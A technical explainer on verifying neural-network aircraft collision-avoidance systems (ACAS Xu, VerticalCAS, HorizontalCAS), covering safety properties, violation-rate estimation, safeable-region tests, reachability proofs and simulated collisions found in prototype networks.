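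2. **Choose a region that fits the purpose.** "Too far away to matter" depends on distance, speed and direction together, so the limits should come from the time before the aircraft could meet, or from how close they would pass. Boniol and colleagues note that their diagrams can handle conditions that link several variables, while tools for networks usually need a separate range for each input. With those tools, several smaller boxes can approximate the region.

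3. **Limit the property to the right previous advisories and values of τ.** A continued turn may be acceptable after a turn but not after COC. It may also be easier to defend at τ = 0, when the aircraft are at the same altitude, than at τ = 100.

4. **Restate it in terms of the advisory issued.** One possible version is:

| Previous advisory | Advisories allowed for a distant intruder |
| --- | --- |
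| COC | COC |
| WL | COC, WL |
| WR | COC, WR |
| SL | COC, WL, SL |
| SR | COC, WR, SR |

The row for WL has the same output condition as φ8. If uncertain states are a concern, a separate property with its own justification can limit the gap between COC and the best advisory.

This version fixes two problems with φ2, which was too strict about COC's rank and too lenient about the turn itself. Suppose the previous advisory was WL. If the network's order from best to worst is WL, SL, WR, SR, COC, φ2 fails because COC is last, but the new property holds because the ownship only continues its turn. If the order is WR, WL, COC, SL, SR, φ2 holds, but the new property fails because the ownship reverses its turn for an aircraft nine nautical miles away.

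5. **Get a domain expert to agree before rerunning the verifier.** This should be someone who knows how these aircraft operate and has no stake in the result. It helps to show them a few specific encounters, without the networks' outputs, and ask which advisories they would accept. Their answers may change the table above. They might reject any continued turn at this distance, for example, or allow one only if the intruder is ahead.

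6. **Run the new property on every network it covers and publish both sets of results.** Networks that satisfied φ2 need testing again, because they may fail the new version. The old verdicts should stay in the record with the reason for the change, so that readers can see which violations disappeared because someone fixed a network and which disappeared because someone rewrote the property.

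## Measuring how much of the input region fails and whether aircraft get there

A verifier returns SAT whether a property fails in one encounter in a billion or in almost all of them. If a counterexample has a clearly negative margin, nearby inputs must fail too, because the scores change continuously with the inputs. But the region where they fail can be tiny.

The number of pieces a search checks before it finds a violation is weak evidence of how much of the input region fails. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tool that divides the region into pieces on which the network is linear and checks them one at a time. On the networks that violate φ3 or φ4, the tool found a violation in the first piece, while for φ2 it could take around 10,000 pieces. The quick finds could mean that a large part of the region fails, or that the search happened to start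 in a piece containing a violation.

### Finding every violating input

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, compute the complete set of violating inputs. They describe sets of inputs and outputs as "stars". A star has a centre, some direction vectors and linear constraints on how far a point may move along each direction. The method has four steps:

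1. Write the property's input region as a star.
2. Pass it through the network. Each layer's weights move the centre and the directions but leave the constraints alone. If a ReLU could be either active or inactive, split the star in two and set that node's value to zero in the inactive part.
3. Intersect each star that reaches the output with the outputs that the property forbids. This only adds constraints.
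4. Apply the new constraints to the original input star. The points that remain are exactly the inputs that violate the property.

Most ReLUs don't need a split on a small region, so the analysis produces far fewer stars than the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. It produced 421 for φ3 on N(2,8). φ3 holds on that network, so Tran and colleagues invented a stricter condition that fails, which forbids a COC score of 15.8 or more when the SR score is 15.09 or less. Sixty stars reached the forbidden outputs, and building the full set of violating inputs from them took about a second.

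The share of the region that fails is the total volume of the violating pieces divided by the volume of the region. The paper shows the violating set in a figure but doesn't give its volume. The fraction of stars with violations, 60 out of 421 or 14%, can't replace this measure because the stars differ in size and a violation may fill only part of one.

### Counting violations of φ2

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* studies how to compute this share, which it calls the violation rate. Its exact method runs a verifier twice on the region, once to look for an input that violates the property and once to look for one that satisfies it. If both exist, the method cuts the region in half and repeats the process on each half, until every piece either fails completely or holds completely. It then adds up the sizes of the failing pieces to get the violation rate. On the ACAS Xu networks, the method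 had not finished after 24 hours.

The paper's faster method, CountingProVe, follows one random path through the cuts:

1. Sample inputs, keep the violating ones, and cut the region along one input so that about half of them fall on each side.
2. Keep one side by the toss of a coin and discard the other. For ACAS Xu, do this at least 45 times.
3. Count the violating inputs in the small piece that is left, and double the count once for each cut.

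Each violating input remains after s coin tosses with probability 2⁻ˢ, so the doubled count is right on average even when the cuts are uneven. A single estimate can still be far too high, so the program lowers each one slightly, repeats the process 350 times and keeps the smallest result. The chance that this result exceeds the true rate is at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%. Counting the satisfying inputs in the same way gives an upper bound on the rate.

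For φ2 on N(2,7), the violation rate is between 2.35% and 5.22%. The paper converts the lower bound into at least 23,547 violating points on a grid with steps of 0.001. That count is 2.35% of 1,001 × 1,001, the size of that grid for two inputs that run from 0 to 1, but φ2 has five inputs. On the networks' rescaled axes, φ2's region contains roughly 200 billion points at that spacing, and 2.35% of them would be about 5 billion. The percentage is safer to quote because the count depends on the grid.

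Across the 34 networks in the full results, the lower bounds run from 0% to 2.35% and the upper bounds from 2.50% to 5.22%. A rate of 2.4% lies within all 34 intervals, so we can't rank the networks from these results, although choosing the safest network is one of the uses the paper proposes.

The list also helps with the disputed total of φ2 violations. It omits N(4,2) and N(5,3) but includes N(3,3), with an interval of 0% to 2.54%. In a separate check, the verifier α,β-CROWN found that N(3,3) and N(4,2) both satisfy φ2. The paper's results therefore support at most 33 violations among these networks, not 34.

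Plain random sampling would give much narrower intervals than CountingProVe. With a million random inputs, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true failure rate within 0.16 percentage points of the observed rate, with 99% confidence. CountingProVe took about four hours per network, used millions of samples to place its cuts and produced intervals almost three percentage points wide. Sampling is weaker when failures are extremely rare, because a million inputs may then contain none.

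Sampling could also settle a disagreement between the two papers. Tran and colleagues list φ2 as safe on N(2,1), N(2,2), N(2,3) and N(5,1), while CountingProVe's lower bounds on the share of the region that fails are above zero for all four. If at least 1.06% of the region fails on N(2,2), as CountingProVe's bound implies, a thousand random inputs would almost certainly include a violation. The *SpecRepair* plot of N(2,1), which shows COC ranked last, is already evidence against the "safe" result for that network, unless the two groups defined φ2 differently.

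### What the percentage assumes

A violation rate of 2.35% means that 2.35% of encounters would violate φ2 if every distance, angle and speed in its region were equally likely. Real traffic is not spread like that. An aircraft that has just received a turn advisory is more likely to have an intruder in some directions than in others, and few encounters pair an ownship flying at 680 knots or more with an almost stationary intruder. The chance of a violation at a given moment of flight is:

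chance of being in the region × chance of a violation once there

The violation rate estimates only the second factor, and only for evenly spread inputs. A rate of 5% is harmless if aircraft never enter the region with the right previous advisory, but a rate of 0.1% could matter a great deal if they spend a lot of time in one corner of it.

Newer tools can work with other distributions. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) divide the input space into boxes, use a verifier to prove that whole boxes satisfy or violate the property, and add up the probabilities of the proven boxes. The total for the violating boxes is a lower bound on the violation rate, and adding the undecided boxes gives an upper bound. Unlike CountingProVe's bounds, these hold with certainty, apart from rounding errors in the sums, which the researchers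 leave for later work. The bounds are valid whenever the user stops the run. Boetius and colleagues also tested φ2 with evenly spread inputs, but their method would accept a distribution fitted to recorded traffic, provided that it gives the probability of any box.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian distribution, which gives more weight to encounters near a central one. It reports the probability that the property holds, so the table below lists one minus that figure, which is the probability of a violation.

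| Network | *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, evenly spread inputs | Li and colleagues, Gaussian inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N(1,6) | not listed | 0% to 1.53% |
| N(2,2) | 1.06% to 4.81% | 0.84% to 7.59% |
| N(2,9) | 0.18% to 2.77% | 0.006% to 4.60% |
| N(3,1) | 1.62% to 4.98% | 2.79% to 7.67% |
| N(3,6) | 1.71% to 4.48% | 1.78% to 8.50% |
| N(3,7) | 0.14% to 2.64% | 0.01% to 7.64% |
| N(4,1) | 0.33% to 3.04% | 0.005% to 3.83% |
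| N(4,7) | 1.67% to 4.33% | 2.07% to 8.66% |
| N(5,3) | not listed | 0% to 2.66% |

For these figures, Li and colleagues describe an output as unsafe when COC has the lowest score, but φ2 is violated when COC has the highest. If their description were correct, the results would mean that the networks hardly ever advise COC for a distant, slow intruder. They probably tested the real φ2 and described it wrongly. Each interval overlaps with the one for evenly spread inputs, and the interval for N(5,3), which satisfies φ2, includes zero.

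For comparison, Li and colleagues also ran an older tool, ProbStar, which put the probability of a violation on N(1,6) at 0.28% or more. If ProbStar used φ2's real condition and kept to its region, N(1,6) violates φ2 even though it covers the case with no previous turn, which the 2017 defence can't explain. Replaying a single violating input through N(1,6) would confirm the violation.

### DeepSafe and the border cases

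The figures so far count every violating input equally, however serious it is. In *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017), people who knew the system looked at individual failures and judged how much they mattered.

Gopinath and colleagues derived the properties they checked from data instead of starting from a written one. They took 2,662,704 inputs with known correct advisories for one network and grouped them into clusters of similar inputs, splitting any cluster that contained more than one advisory. They then assumed that every input close enough to a cluster's centre should get the cluster's advisory, and used Reluplex to search for exceptions, where the network gives a different advisory. The size of the dataset closely matches one network's share of the prototype table, so the known advisories may have come from that table. If they did, the exceptions are compression errors.

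The clustering produced 7,246 clusters, 146 of them with a single input. Gopinath and colleagues searched the 40 densest for up to 12 hours each. Reluplex proved 18 clusters safe and found exceptions in six. For most of the others, the search ran out of time on at least some advisories.

The network's developers then asked that an exception count as a failure only if it had the same relative heading (ψ) and the same two speeds as nearby inputs that the network handled correctly. Gopinath and colleagues therefore repeated the search on two slices of each cluster, letting only the distance and angle to the intruder vary. One slice fixed the heading and speeds at the cluster's centre, and the other fixed them at their most common combination in the cluster. Exceptions remained in four of the six clusters.

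Domain experts agreed that the remaining exceptions were valid but called them small-range or border cases, not interesting or crucial enough to worry about. They described ACAS Xu as fairly robust. The paper gives no further reasons. "Small-range" could mean that the failing area was small or that the aircraft were close together. Aircraft that close have little time to recover from a wrong turn, although sometimes no advisory can help them.

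In three of the four pictured exceptions, the network confuses a strong left with a strong right, and in the fourth it gives a strong right instead of COC. A left-right swap can be harmless, though none of these errors looks minor at first. When an intruder is straight ahead, turning either way may work equally well, and the table has to switch from one to the other somewhere. If the network switches a few feet too early, the error hardly matters, provided the network then keeps to the same side.

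Three checks would support dismissing a border case:

- **The table has a border there.** At least one neighbouring grid point should have the network's advisory.
- **The two advisories cost about the same.** The table's scores show the extra cost of following the network for one step.
- **The aircraft soon leave the failing area.** At a closing speed of 1,000 feet per second, they cross a strip 500 feet deep in half a second. Two aircraft on parallel courses at similar speeds could stay in it for a minute and receive the same bad advisory every second.

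The experts judged only a few exceptions from 40 clusters of one network. Their judgement doesn't cover the other 44 networks, and it doesn't make the violations of φ2 or φ8 acceptable.

### Whether the system can reach a violating state

All these methods choose the geometry and the previous advisory separately, but the two are linked in flight. The system uses N(4,1) only if it issued a strong left one second earlier, so a φ2 violation on N(4,1) can occur only if something led the system to issue that advisory. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* raises the question of how likely violations are in normal operation but answers it with the violation rate for evenly spread inputs. The rest of this section is an argument from the definitions and simple geometry, not a published result.

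Suppose the previous advisory was SL and an almost stationary intruder is 57,000 feet away. The distance can change by at most 1,260 feet in one second, so the intruder was at least 55,740 feet away when the system issued SL. An encounter starts with COC as the previous advisory, so one of the nine networks N(1,y) must have issued the first turn. This could have happened in several ways.

**The turn began at long range.** The intruder comes into range at 60,760 feet and leaves φ2's region at about 55,948 feet. If the ownship flies straight towards it, this takes about four seconds, so the system would have to advise a turn almost immediately, at least 44 seconds before the aircraft could meet. That seems early. A verifier could determine whether this can happen by checking whether all nine N(1,y) networks always give COC in φ2's region. Reluplex proved something similar for N(1,1) with φ6,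 but only for a narrow range of headings. The standard table for a previous COC seems to contain some turns in this region, so the answer isn't obvious.

**The turn began closer in and continued.** If the first turn came at 20,000 feet, the distance would have to grow by almost 36,000 feet. That takes at least 28 seconds, during which a strong left would turn the ownship by about 85 degrees. The system would have to keep advising the turn long after the aircraft had started to move apart. At 1,145 feet per second, a strong turn follows a circle about 43,700 feet across, so an ownship that starts one within 10,000 feet of a stationary intruder never gets as far away as φ2 requires.

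**Another intruder may have caused the turn.** If the system stores one previous advisory for the whole aircraft, a strong left issued to avoid a nearby intruder would also select N(4,y) for a distant one, and the state in φ2 would be quite ordinary. If the system stores a separate previous advisory for each intruder, this can't happen.

A sensor might first overestimate the intruder's speed, which could trigger a turn, and then correct the estimate to less than 60 feet per second.

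A strong left could already be in force in φ2's region, but with a single intruder and accurate measurements, that would require either a very early alert or a very long turn. N(4,9) also applies only if the strong left was issued when τ, the time until loss of vertical separation, was about 100 seconds, and strong turns are rare that early.

One violation can help cause the next. The best advisory in a φ2 counterexample is always a turn, so the next step again uses a network whose previous advisory is a turn, unless the weighting or the online costs change the advisory. An aircraft could therefore keep turning for several seconds.

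A verifier can test part of this without simulating any flights. To check whether the previous advisory could have been strong left (SL), it would search all distances above about 54,700 feet, with φ2's speeds and any angles, for an input where a network with a different previous advisory gives SL. If there is none, a strong left can't begin at those distances and speeds. Ruling out a long turn that began closer in requires following the aircraft step by step, either forwards or, as researchers do when they start from a collision, backwards.

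In the φ7 violation on N(1,9), the previous advisory is COC, so the forbidden strong turn could be the first advisory the aircraft receives.

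## Testing whether an advisory still leaves a way out

The ten properties of 2017 came from people's sense of what a reasonable advisory looks like. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), Julian and Kochenderfer, who had helped write the properties, call them sanity checks that ought to hold but can't guarantee safety over time. The alternative is to derive a property from how aircraft move, as Jeannin and colleagues did for the airliner tables. An advisory is then unsafe at a state if following it leads to a near mid-air collision that no later advisory can prevent.

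Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues adapted this test to neural networks in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019). They built a simplified system called VerticalCAS, loosely based on an early prototype for airliners, and published its code. VerticalCAS has both a table and networks trained on that table, so anyone can look up what the table does at a state where a network fails.

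VerticalCAS differs from ACAS Xu in two ways that can easily cause mistakes. It advises climbs and descents, so its τ is the time until horizontal separation falls below 500 feet. It also issues the advisory with the highest score.

### The equations of motion

VerticalCAS has nine advisories: COC, "do not climb", "do not descend", and six climb or descent advisories. An ordinary climb or descent advisory requires at least 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) and an acceleration of at least g/4, or 8.05 feet per second squared. The strengthened versions require 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute and at least g/3, or 10.7 feet per second squared.

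Suppose the ownship's vertical speed is v, the advisory's target is v_target and the acceleration is a. Until the aircraft reaches the target, its change in height after t seconds is:

height change = v · t + ½ · a · t²

After that it holds the target speed:

height change = v_target · t − (v_target − v)² / (2a)

For a descent advisory, v_target and a are negative. A pilot who already complies with the advisory is assumed to keep the current speed. The safe region for an advisory contains every intruder position that stays at least 100 feet above or below this path once horizontal separation is lost.

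Julian and colleagues use the larger "safeable" region to allow for later advisories. They let the aircraft follow the advisory until the next update, then check whether the strongest climb or the strongest descent would avoid the intruder. If either would, the advisory is safeable.

A hypothetical encounter shows the difference. The intruder is flying level, 4,100 feet ahead of the ownship and 240 feet below it, and the two aircraft are closing at 600 feet per second. They lose horizontal separation after (4,100 − 500) / 600 = 6 seconds and reach their closest horizontal approach 0.8 seconds later. The ownship is descending at 60 feet per second.

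| Advisories followed | Ownship's height change after 6 seconds | Position relative to the intruder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Climb at 1,500 throughout | −215 feet | 25 feet above |
| Climb at 1,500 for 1 second, then the strongest climb | −182 feet | 58 feet above |
| Climb at 1,500 for 1 second, then the strongest descent | −316 feet | 76 feet below |
| Descend at 1,500 throughout | −360 feet | 120 feet below |

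The first row comes from the first equation: −60 × 6 + ½ × 8.05 × 36 = −215. An ordinary climb is unsafe here, and one second of it is enough to rule out both escapes. The descent advisory works because the ownship is already descending faster than the advisory requires and continues at that rate. A network that advises the climb has made a serious error, and we can conclude this without judging which advisory looks sensible.

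### Replacing curves with straight lines

The boundary of a safeable region is partly a parabola, while Reluplex accepts only linear constraints. Julian and colleagues prepared the regions in four steps:

1. Remove the positions from which no advisory can guarantee an escape, since the network can't be blamed for them.
2. Divide the ownship's vertical speeds, from −100 to 100 feet per second, into 100 ranges of 2 feet per second, and draw each boundary for the worst speed in its range.
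3. Replace each curve with short straight lines, using chords or tangents, whichever makes the unsafe region larger.
4. Cut the result into thin slices, each with a lower and upper limit on τ and one straight line above and below. Ask Reluplex whether the network gives the forbidden advisory anywhere in the slice.

If Reluplex finds no counterexample in the enlarged region, there is none in the real one either. A counterexample it does find might lie in the added strip, but the strip is thin, because at an acceleration of g/4 a chord across one second of the parabola is at most one foot away from it. The range of vertical speeds can cause a larger error, since a difference of 2 feet per second becomes 12 feet after six seconds. Substituting the counterexample's exact speed into the original equations removes both errors.

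The researchers repeated part of the search with lines covering between an eighth of a second and two seconds, once with an enlarged region and once with a reduced one. They found 1,476 counterexamples every time. They think this is because most counterexamples lie where the boundary is straight anyway.

The test makes a cruder assumption about closing speed, which isn't an input to the networks. It allows for two aircraft staying within 500 feet of each other horizontally forever, so the escape has to work forever too. Some counterexamples would be harmless if the aircraft passed each other in two seconds.

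### Nearly 4,000 unsafe advisories

Julian and colleagues trained nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Each network had six hidden layers of 45 nodes. They ran 42,032 searches, with an update every second, and found 3,957 counterexamples in 11 hours, which is 9.41% of the searches (the paper prints 9.14%, probably with two digits swapped).

| Advisory given by the network | Counterexamples |
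| --- | --- |
| COC | 2,605 |
| Do not climb, do not descend | 91 |
| Climb or descend at 1,500 | 340 |
| Strengthened climb or descent at 1,500 | 510 |
| Strengthened climb or descent at 2,500 | 411 |

Each search covers one slice and reports at most one input, so 9.4% is the share of slices with at least one bad input, not the share of encounters. Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020) counted inputs instead in *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*. They trained two new networks of the same size on VerticalCAS tables and found unsafeable advisories at 0.22% of inputs after COC and 0.20% after a climb advisory.

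When the previous advisory was COC, the 2019 counterexamples were most common about seven seconds before loss of horizontal separation. At that point the aircraft can still escape, but not if it first spends a second moving in the wrong direction.

COC accounts for two-thirds of the total. It lets the pilot choose any vertical speed, so the test has to allow for a pilot who moves towards the intruder. This makes the test harder for COC to pass than for an advisory with a fixed direction. Still, Julian and colleagues plotted one of these states and judged that a collision was imminent and COC was unsafe.

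### Whether the table gives the same advisories

Julian and colleagues had the table, but they don't report looking up its advisory at the 3,957 states. Doing so would have shown whether each fault began in the table or in the network. Their explanations for two groups of counterexamples suggest different sources.

For COC, the table is a likely cause. The plotted counterexample lies within a large area where the network gives COC, so a slightly misplaced border doesn't explain it. The researchers also knew that their optimised policy tends to give COC when a collision is imminent and unavoidable. To work around this, VerticalCAS uses the advisory for τ = 6 whenever less than six seconds remain. The policy may also give COC in states where escape is still possible. The researchers suggest refining both the policy and the network, which would make sense if the table is partly at fault.

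Many other counterexamples lie on the border between "climb" and "descend", and Julian and colleagues attribute these to the network's approximation error. At some values of τ, the states where only a climb works and the states where only a descent works meet at a single point. The network must switch advisories exactly there, and it misses slightly. The table would probably miss too, because nearest-point lookup can switch only halfway between two grid altitudes, and that midpoint may not be where those states meet. A network that reproduced the table perfectly could therefore fail the same test.

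The researchers concluded that the requirement was too strict. They proposed testing only states from which at least two advisories leave a way out, which gives the network some room to switch. This would remove many border cases from the list, but an aircraft that reaches one of the omitted states can still get the wrong advisory, so relying on this test would also require showing that aircraft never reach those states.

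Mell and colleagues built networks that push an advisory's score below all the others wherever that advisory is unsafeable, which removed every violation. Agreement with the table hardly changed after COC (96.87% before, 96.69% after) and rose slightly after a climb advisory (93.89% to 94.78%). These figures don't show whether the table ever gave the forbidden advisories, because those advisories affected only about 0.2% of inputs. Agreement would barely have changed even if the table had given every one of them. The constrained networks were also about ten times larger, which could have improved their accuracy elsewhere.

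### An exact check of the same kind of network

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, later avoided relying on the straight-line approximation alone. Their tool uses straight lines to find suspicious regions, then checks the original curved constraints inside each one. They tested VerticalCAS networks with six layers of 45 nodes against level-flying intruders, with 6 to 40 seconds left, and ignored the COC advisory.

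The test is based on a theorem by Jeannin and colleagues. According to *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), the theorem assumes that the initial advisory is safe if the pilot follows it indefinitely. If the system then either keeps the current advisory at each step or issues a new one that is also safe indefinitely, the aircraft never collide. A counterexample therefore begins at a state where keeping the old advisory would have been safe.

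The networks for a previous "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed. The other six failed:

| Previous advisory | Regions with counterexamples |
| --- | --- |
| Descend at 1,500 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 | 34,658 |
| Strengthened descent at 1,500 | 5,360 |
| Strengthened climb at 1,500 | 11,323 |
| Strengthened descent at 2,500 | 5,259 |
| Strengthened climb at 2,500 | 7,846 |

These regions differ in size, so the counts don't show which networks are more dangerous. In one plainly dangerous case, the network issues a strengthened descent after an advisory to climb, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. Such reversals also stand out in the 2019 results, with 117 counterexamples for that pair of advisories.

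The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact check because the approximation alone produced false counterexamples. Teuber and colleagues conclude that the 2019 method is not enough to prove safety. Their own two proofs are also narrow, since the same networks produced counterexamples when they let the intruder climb or descend.

### Following every possible encounter

To find out whether aircraft using the networks could ever collide, Julian and Kochenderfer used reachability analysis, which follows all possible encounters at once:

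1. Divide the states into small cells, and use a verifier to find every advisory the network gives anywhere in each cell.
2. Start with all the cells an encounter can begin in.
3. For each cell and each of its advisories, calculate where the aircraft could be one second later, and mark every cell that overlaps this area.
4. Repeat until a marked cell contains a near mid-air collision or the set of marked cells stops changing.

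Every approximation only adds encounters, so if no collision cell is marked, the network is safe under the assumed motion. A marked collision cell doesn't prove the network unsafe, because the path to it may combine advisories and positions that can't occur together.

The assumed motion also has to be narrower than the range the table was optimised for, because reachability counts every possible collision, however unlikely. Julian and Kochenderfer began with one fixed acceleration for each climb or descent advisory and then widened the range until the proof failed. For VerticalCAS with a level-flying intruder, the guaranteed vertical separation was:

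| Allowed deviation in acceleration (feet per second squared) | When horizontal separation is lost | Once the reachable set stops changing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 390 feet | 530 feet |
| 3 | 200 feet | 510 feet |
| 5 | 101 feet | 420 feet |
| 6 | 12 feet | no proof |

So the networks are safe for a pilot whose acceleration is within 5 feet per second squared of the ordinary 12.2. This is consistent with the thousands of unsafe advisories from the earlier networks, partly because these are different networks, with five layers of 25 nodes and no input for the intruder's vertical speed. The encounters also begin up to 40 seconds early or at the edge of the altitude range, so the system has time to steer away from the states where it would fail. It remains unknown whether aircraft using the earlier networks would reach any of the 3,957 states.

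### Pilot delay and sensor error

The proof fails if pilots may take up to three seconds to respond. Julian and Kochenderfer had already found this in March 2019 with even smaller networks, in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*. In their example, the ownship is slightly below the intruder and gets an advisory to descend. The pilot is still following an older advisory and climbs through the intruder's altitude. Because the ownship is now above the intruder, the network switches its advisory to "climb" just as the pilot starts to follow the advisory to descend. The cycle can repeat until the aircraft meet.

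Each advisory in this cycle is reasonable for the position at that moment, so checking a property of single outputs could easily miss the problem. The researchers fixed the problem outside the network by adding a rule that prevents a second reversal. With that rule, both studies proved the system safe despite the three-second delay.

The 2021 paper *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* assumes worse pilots, with the ownship responding a second late and accelerating in the wrong direction 20% of the time. A yes-or-no test would reject almost any system under these assumptions, so the paper instead calculates an upper limit on the probability of a near mid-air collision from each cell.

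Julian and Kochenderfer also built HorizontalCAS, which gives the same five turn advisories as ACAS Xu. Its 40 networks matched the advisory in the table they were trained on 97.9% of the time. With fixed turn rates and an intruder that flies straight, the analysis guaranteed a horizontal separation of 1,046 feet. The proof failed when the turn rates were allowed to vary slightly. The researchers then lowered the penalty for alerts, computed a new table and trained new networks on it. These networks alerted more often and stayed safe with turn-rate deviations of 0.2 degrees per second, so the improvement came from changing the penalty used to compute the table.

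Sensor error caused more trouble. When measured positions could be wrong by up to 5% of the distance, the network could advise either a strong left or a strong right in many cells, whatever the previous advisory. In the analysis, it could then keep switching sides until the aircraft collided. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalizing reversals more heavily or forbidding repeated ones, but they don't report testing either change with sensor error.

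The analysis covered the networks but not the tables, so it can't show whether compression made either system less safe. Checking the tables wouldn't require a network verifier, because one can read the advisories for each cell directly. Irfan and colleagues compared the network with the table for ACAS sXu and found that the guarantee for the network was larger.

### What carries over to ACAS Xu

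HorizontalCAS resembles ACAS Xu, but the proof covers a much smaller problem:

| | HorizontalCAS | The 45 prototype networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States in the table | 21.8 million | 120 million |
| Ownship speed (feet per second) | 200 | 100 to 1,200 |
| Intruder speed (feet per second) | 185 | 0 to 1,200 |
| Hidden layers | five of 25 nodes | six of 50 nodes |
| Largest τ in the networks | 60 seconds | 100 seconds |

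The researchers also invented the costs behind both simplified tables, so a safe VerticalCAS or HorizontalCAS network says nothing directly about N(2,9), and neither does an unsafe one. (Bak and Tran's collisions come from flying the prototype networks themselves.)

The test itself still applies to ACAS Xu counterexamples. A reader can let the ownship follow the advisory for one second, then try a strong left and a strong right, and see whether either keeps the aircraft 500 feet apart when vertical separation runs out. The φ8 violation would probably pass, because it occurs with 100 seconds left and one second of a wrong turn changes the heading by at most three degrees. Passing would not show that the network is safe, though. The network could repeat the wrong turn every second, and only the advisory that removed the last way out would fail, so a reader has to apply the test at every step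 of the encounter.

The intruder's speed can also make safety hard to prove. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove HorizontalCAS safe when the intruder was as fast as the ownship, because an intruder that can turn freely may chase the ownship into a collision. The region of φ8 includes faster intruders coming from behind, so a proof there would need to limit how the intruder can turn.

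## Flying the networks through whole encounters

Bak and Tran tested the actual 45 prototype networks over whole encounters, from first contact to the end. They tried to prove that an aircraft following the networks never has a near mid-air collision, but their program found such collisions within a minute.

### Searching backwards from a collision

The researchers made the conditions easy for the networks, so sensor noise, slow pilots and unpredictable intruders can't explain a collision. The sensors are perfect, and the ownship obeys every advisory immediately, turning at exactly the advised rate or flying straight on COC. Both aircraft keep a constant speed and the intruder never turns. Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the networks' range, and with COC as the previous advisory. The aircraft either stay at the same altitude (τ is always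 0) or converge steadily (τ falls by one each second).

The simulated system lacks ACAS Xu's online costs. In two of the published collisions, a weak right follows a strong right one second later, a change that one of those costs discourages. The complete system might have given different advisories.

Following every possible encounter forwards would take far too long, and nearly all of them are harmless. Bak and Tran work backwards from the collisions instead:

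1. Divide all collision states into small blocks by position, heading, speeds, previous advisory and whether the altitudes are equal or converging. The first attempt used 1,267,200 blocks.
2. For each block, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier if the ownship was following that previous advisory. This step is exact.
3. Round the earlier states to a grid, run the networks on the rounded states, and keep only those where a network really gives that advisory.
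4. Repeat until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. In the first case no encounter leads to this block, and in the second at least one does.
5. Fly that encounter forwards with the original networks and no rounding. If it ends in a collision, the collision is real. If it doesn't, use a finer grid and search again.

Because of step 5, the published collisions don't depend on the rounding, but a "safe" verdict applies only to the rounded system. The program also checks the distance only once per second. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision circle between checks, so the method can miss collisions.

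### Four collisions

Bak and Tran published four collisions with full second-by-second traces. In the table, speeds are in feet per second and distances in feet.

| Encounter | Own speed | Intruder speed | Distance at first turn | Distance at the end | Distance if the ownship had flown straight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge of range | 140.4 | 1,113.2 | 59,661 | 309 | about 490 |
| Turn back into the path | 114.3 | 1,100.3 | 54,540 | 254 | about 4,260 |
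| Fast ownship | 964.1 | 1,198.4 | 53,264 | 498.5 | about 56,000 |
| Bearing wrap | 110.8 | 390.1 | 35,437 | 471 | about 75 |

The last column is not in the paper, but it follows from the published starting states. If the intruder starts at (x, y) relative to the ownship and moves at (p, q) relative to it, then in straight flight:

closest distance = |x·q − y·p| / √(p² + q²)

For the fast ownship, the column gives the distance when vertical separation is lost, because being close counts as a near mid-air collision only at that point. The other three encounters take place at equal altitude.

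In the edge-of-range and bearing-wrap encounters, the aircraft would have come within 500 feet of each other even without the networks, and the networks failed to prevent this. The networks caused the other two collisions.

**Edge of range.** The networks advise a right turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft still collide 56 seconds later. That was enough time to avoid the collision, but the networks advised a weak right for most of the encounter, which was too gentle. When the turn began, the ownship was about 6,200 feet to one side of the intruder's track and flying towards it. A strong right turn held for 37 seconds, followed by straight flight, would have kept it about 2,600 feet from that track. A strong left for 23 seconds would have kept it about 4,500 feet away. Bak and Tran point to the ownship's low speed and suggest extending the range so the turn can start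 earlier. That would need new training data and new networks, since the range comes from the table.

A weak turn at long range could also be the best-scoring advisory in the table, because a turn that can be strengthened later may have the lowest expected cost. This collision is therefore weak evidence of a compression error. The researchers also suggest adding a "do not turn" advisory, but straight flight would have brought these two aircraft within about 490 feet of each other.

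**Turn back into the path.** The intruder comes from behind and to the left. If both aircraft flew straight, it would cross well behind the ownship and overtake it on the right, about 4,260 feet away. The networks advise COC for seven seconds and then a weak right turn, towards the side where the intruder is about to pass. They keep advising right turns until the collision.

The first weak right, from N(1,1), is the mistake to investigate. φ6 requires COC from N(1,1) for distant intruders, but only over a narrow range of headings that excludes the one in this encounter.

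The table's design may explain why the turn continued. After two seconds of turning, the projected closest distance falls to about 3,950 feet, low enough for the table's 4,000-foot COC penalty to apply. If the released networks learned that penalty, it began to discourage straight flight just after the wrong turn had started. Switching to a left turn would have counted as a reversal.

**Fast ownship.** If both aircraft flew straight, they would pass about 4,700 feet apart with 36 seconds of vertical separation left, then fly away from each other. The networks instead turn the ownship right by 115 degrees, until it is flying almost parallel to the intruder and just ahead of it. The two aircraft are still close to each other when they reach the same altitude.

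Bak and Tran observe that stopping the right turn in the last few seconds would apparently have avoided the collision. The trace supports this. Flying straight for the last 12 seconds would have left almost 2,000 feet between the aircraft, and flying straight for only the last 7 seconds would have left about 830 feet.

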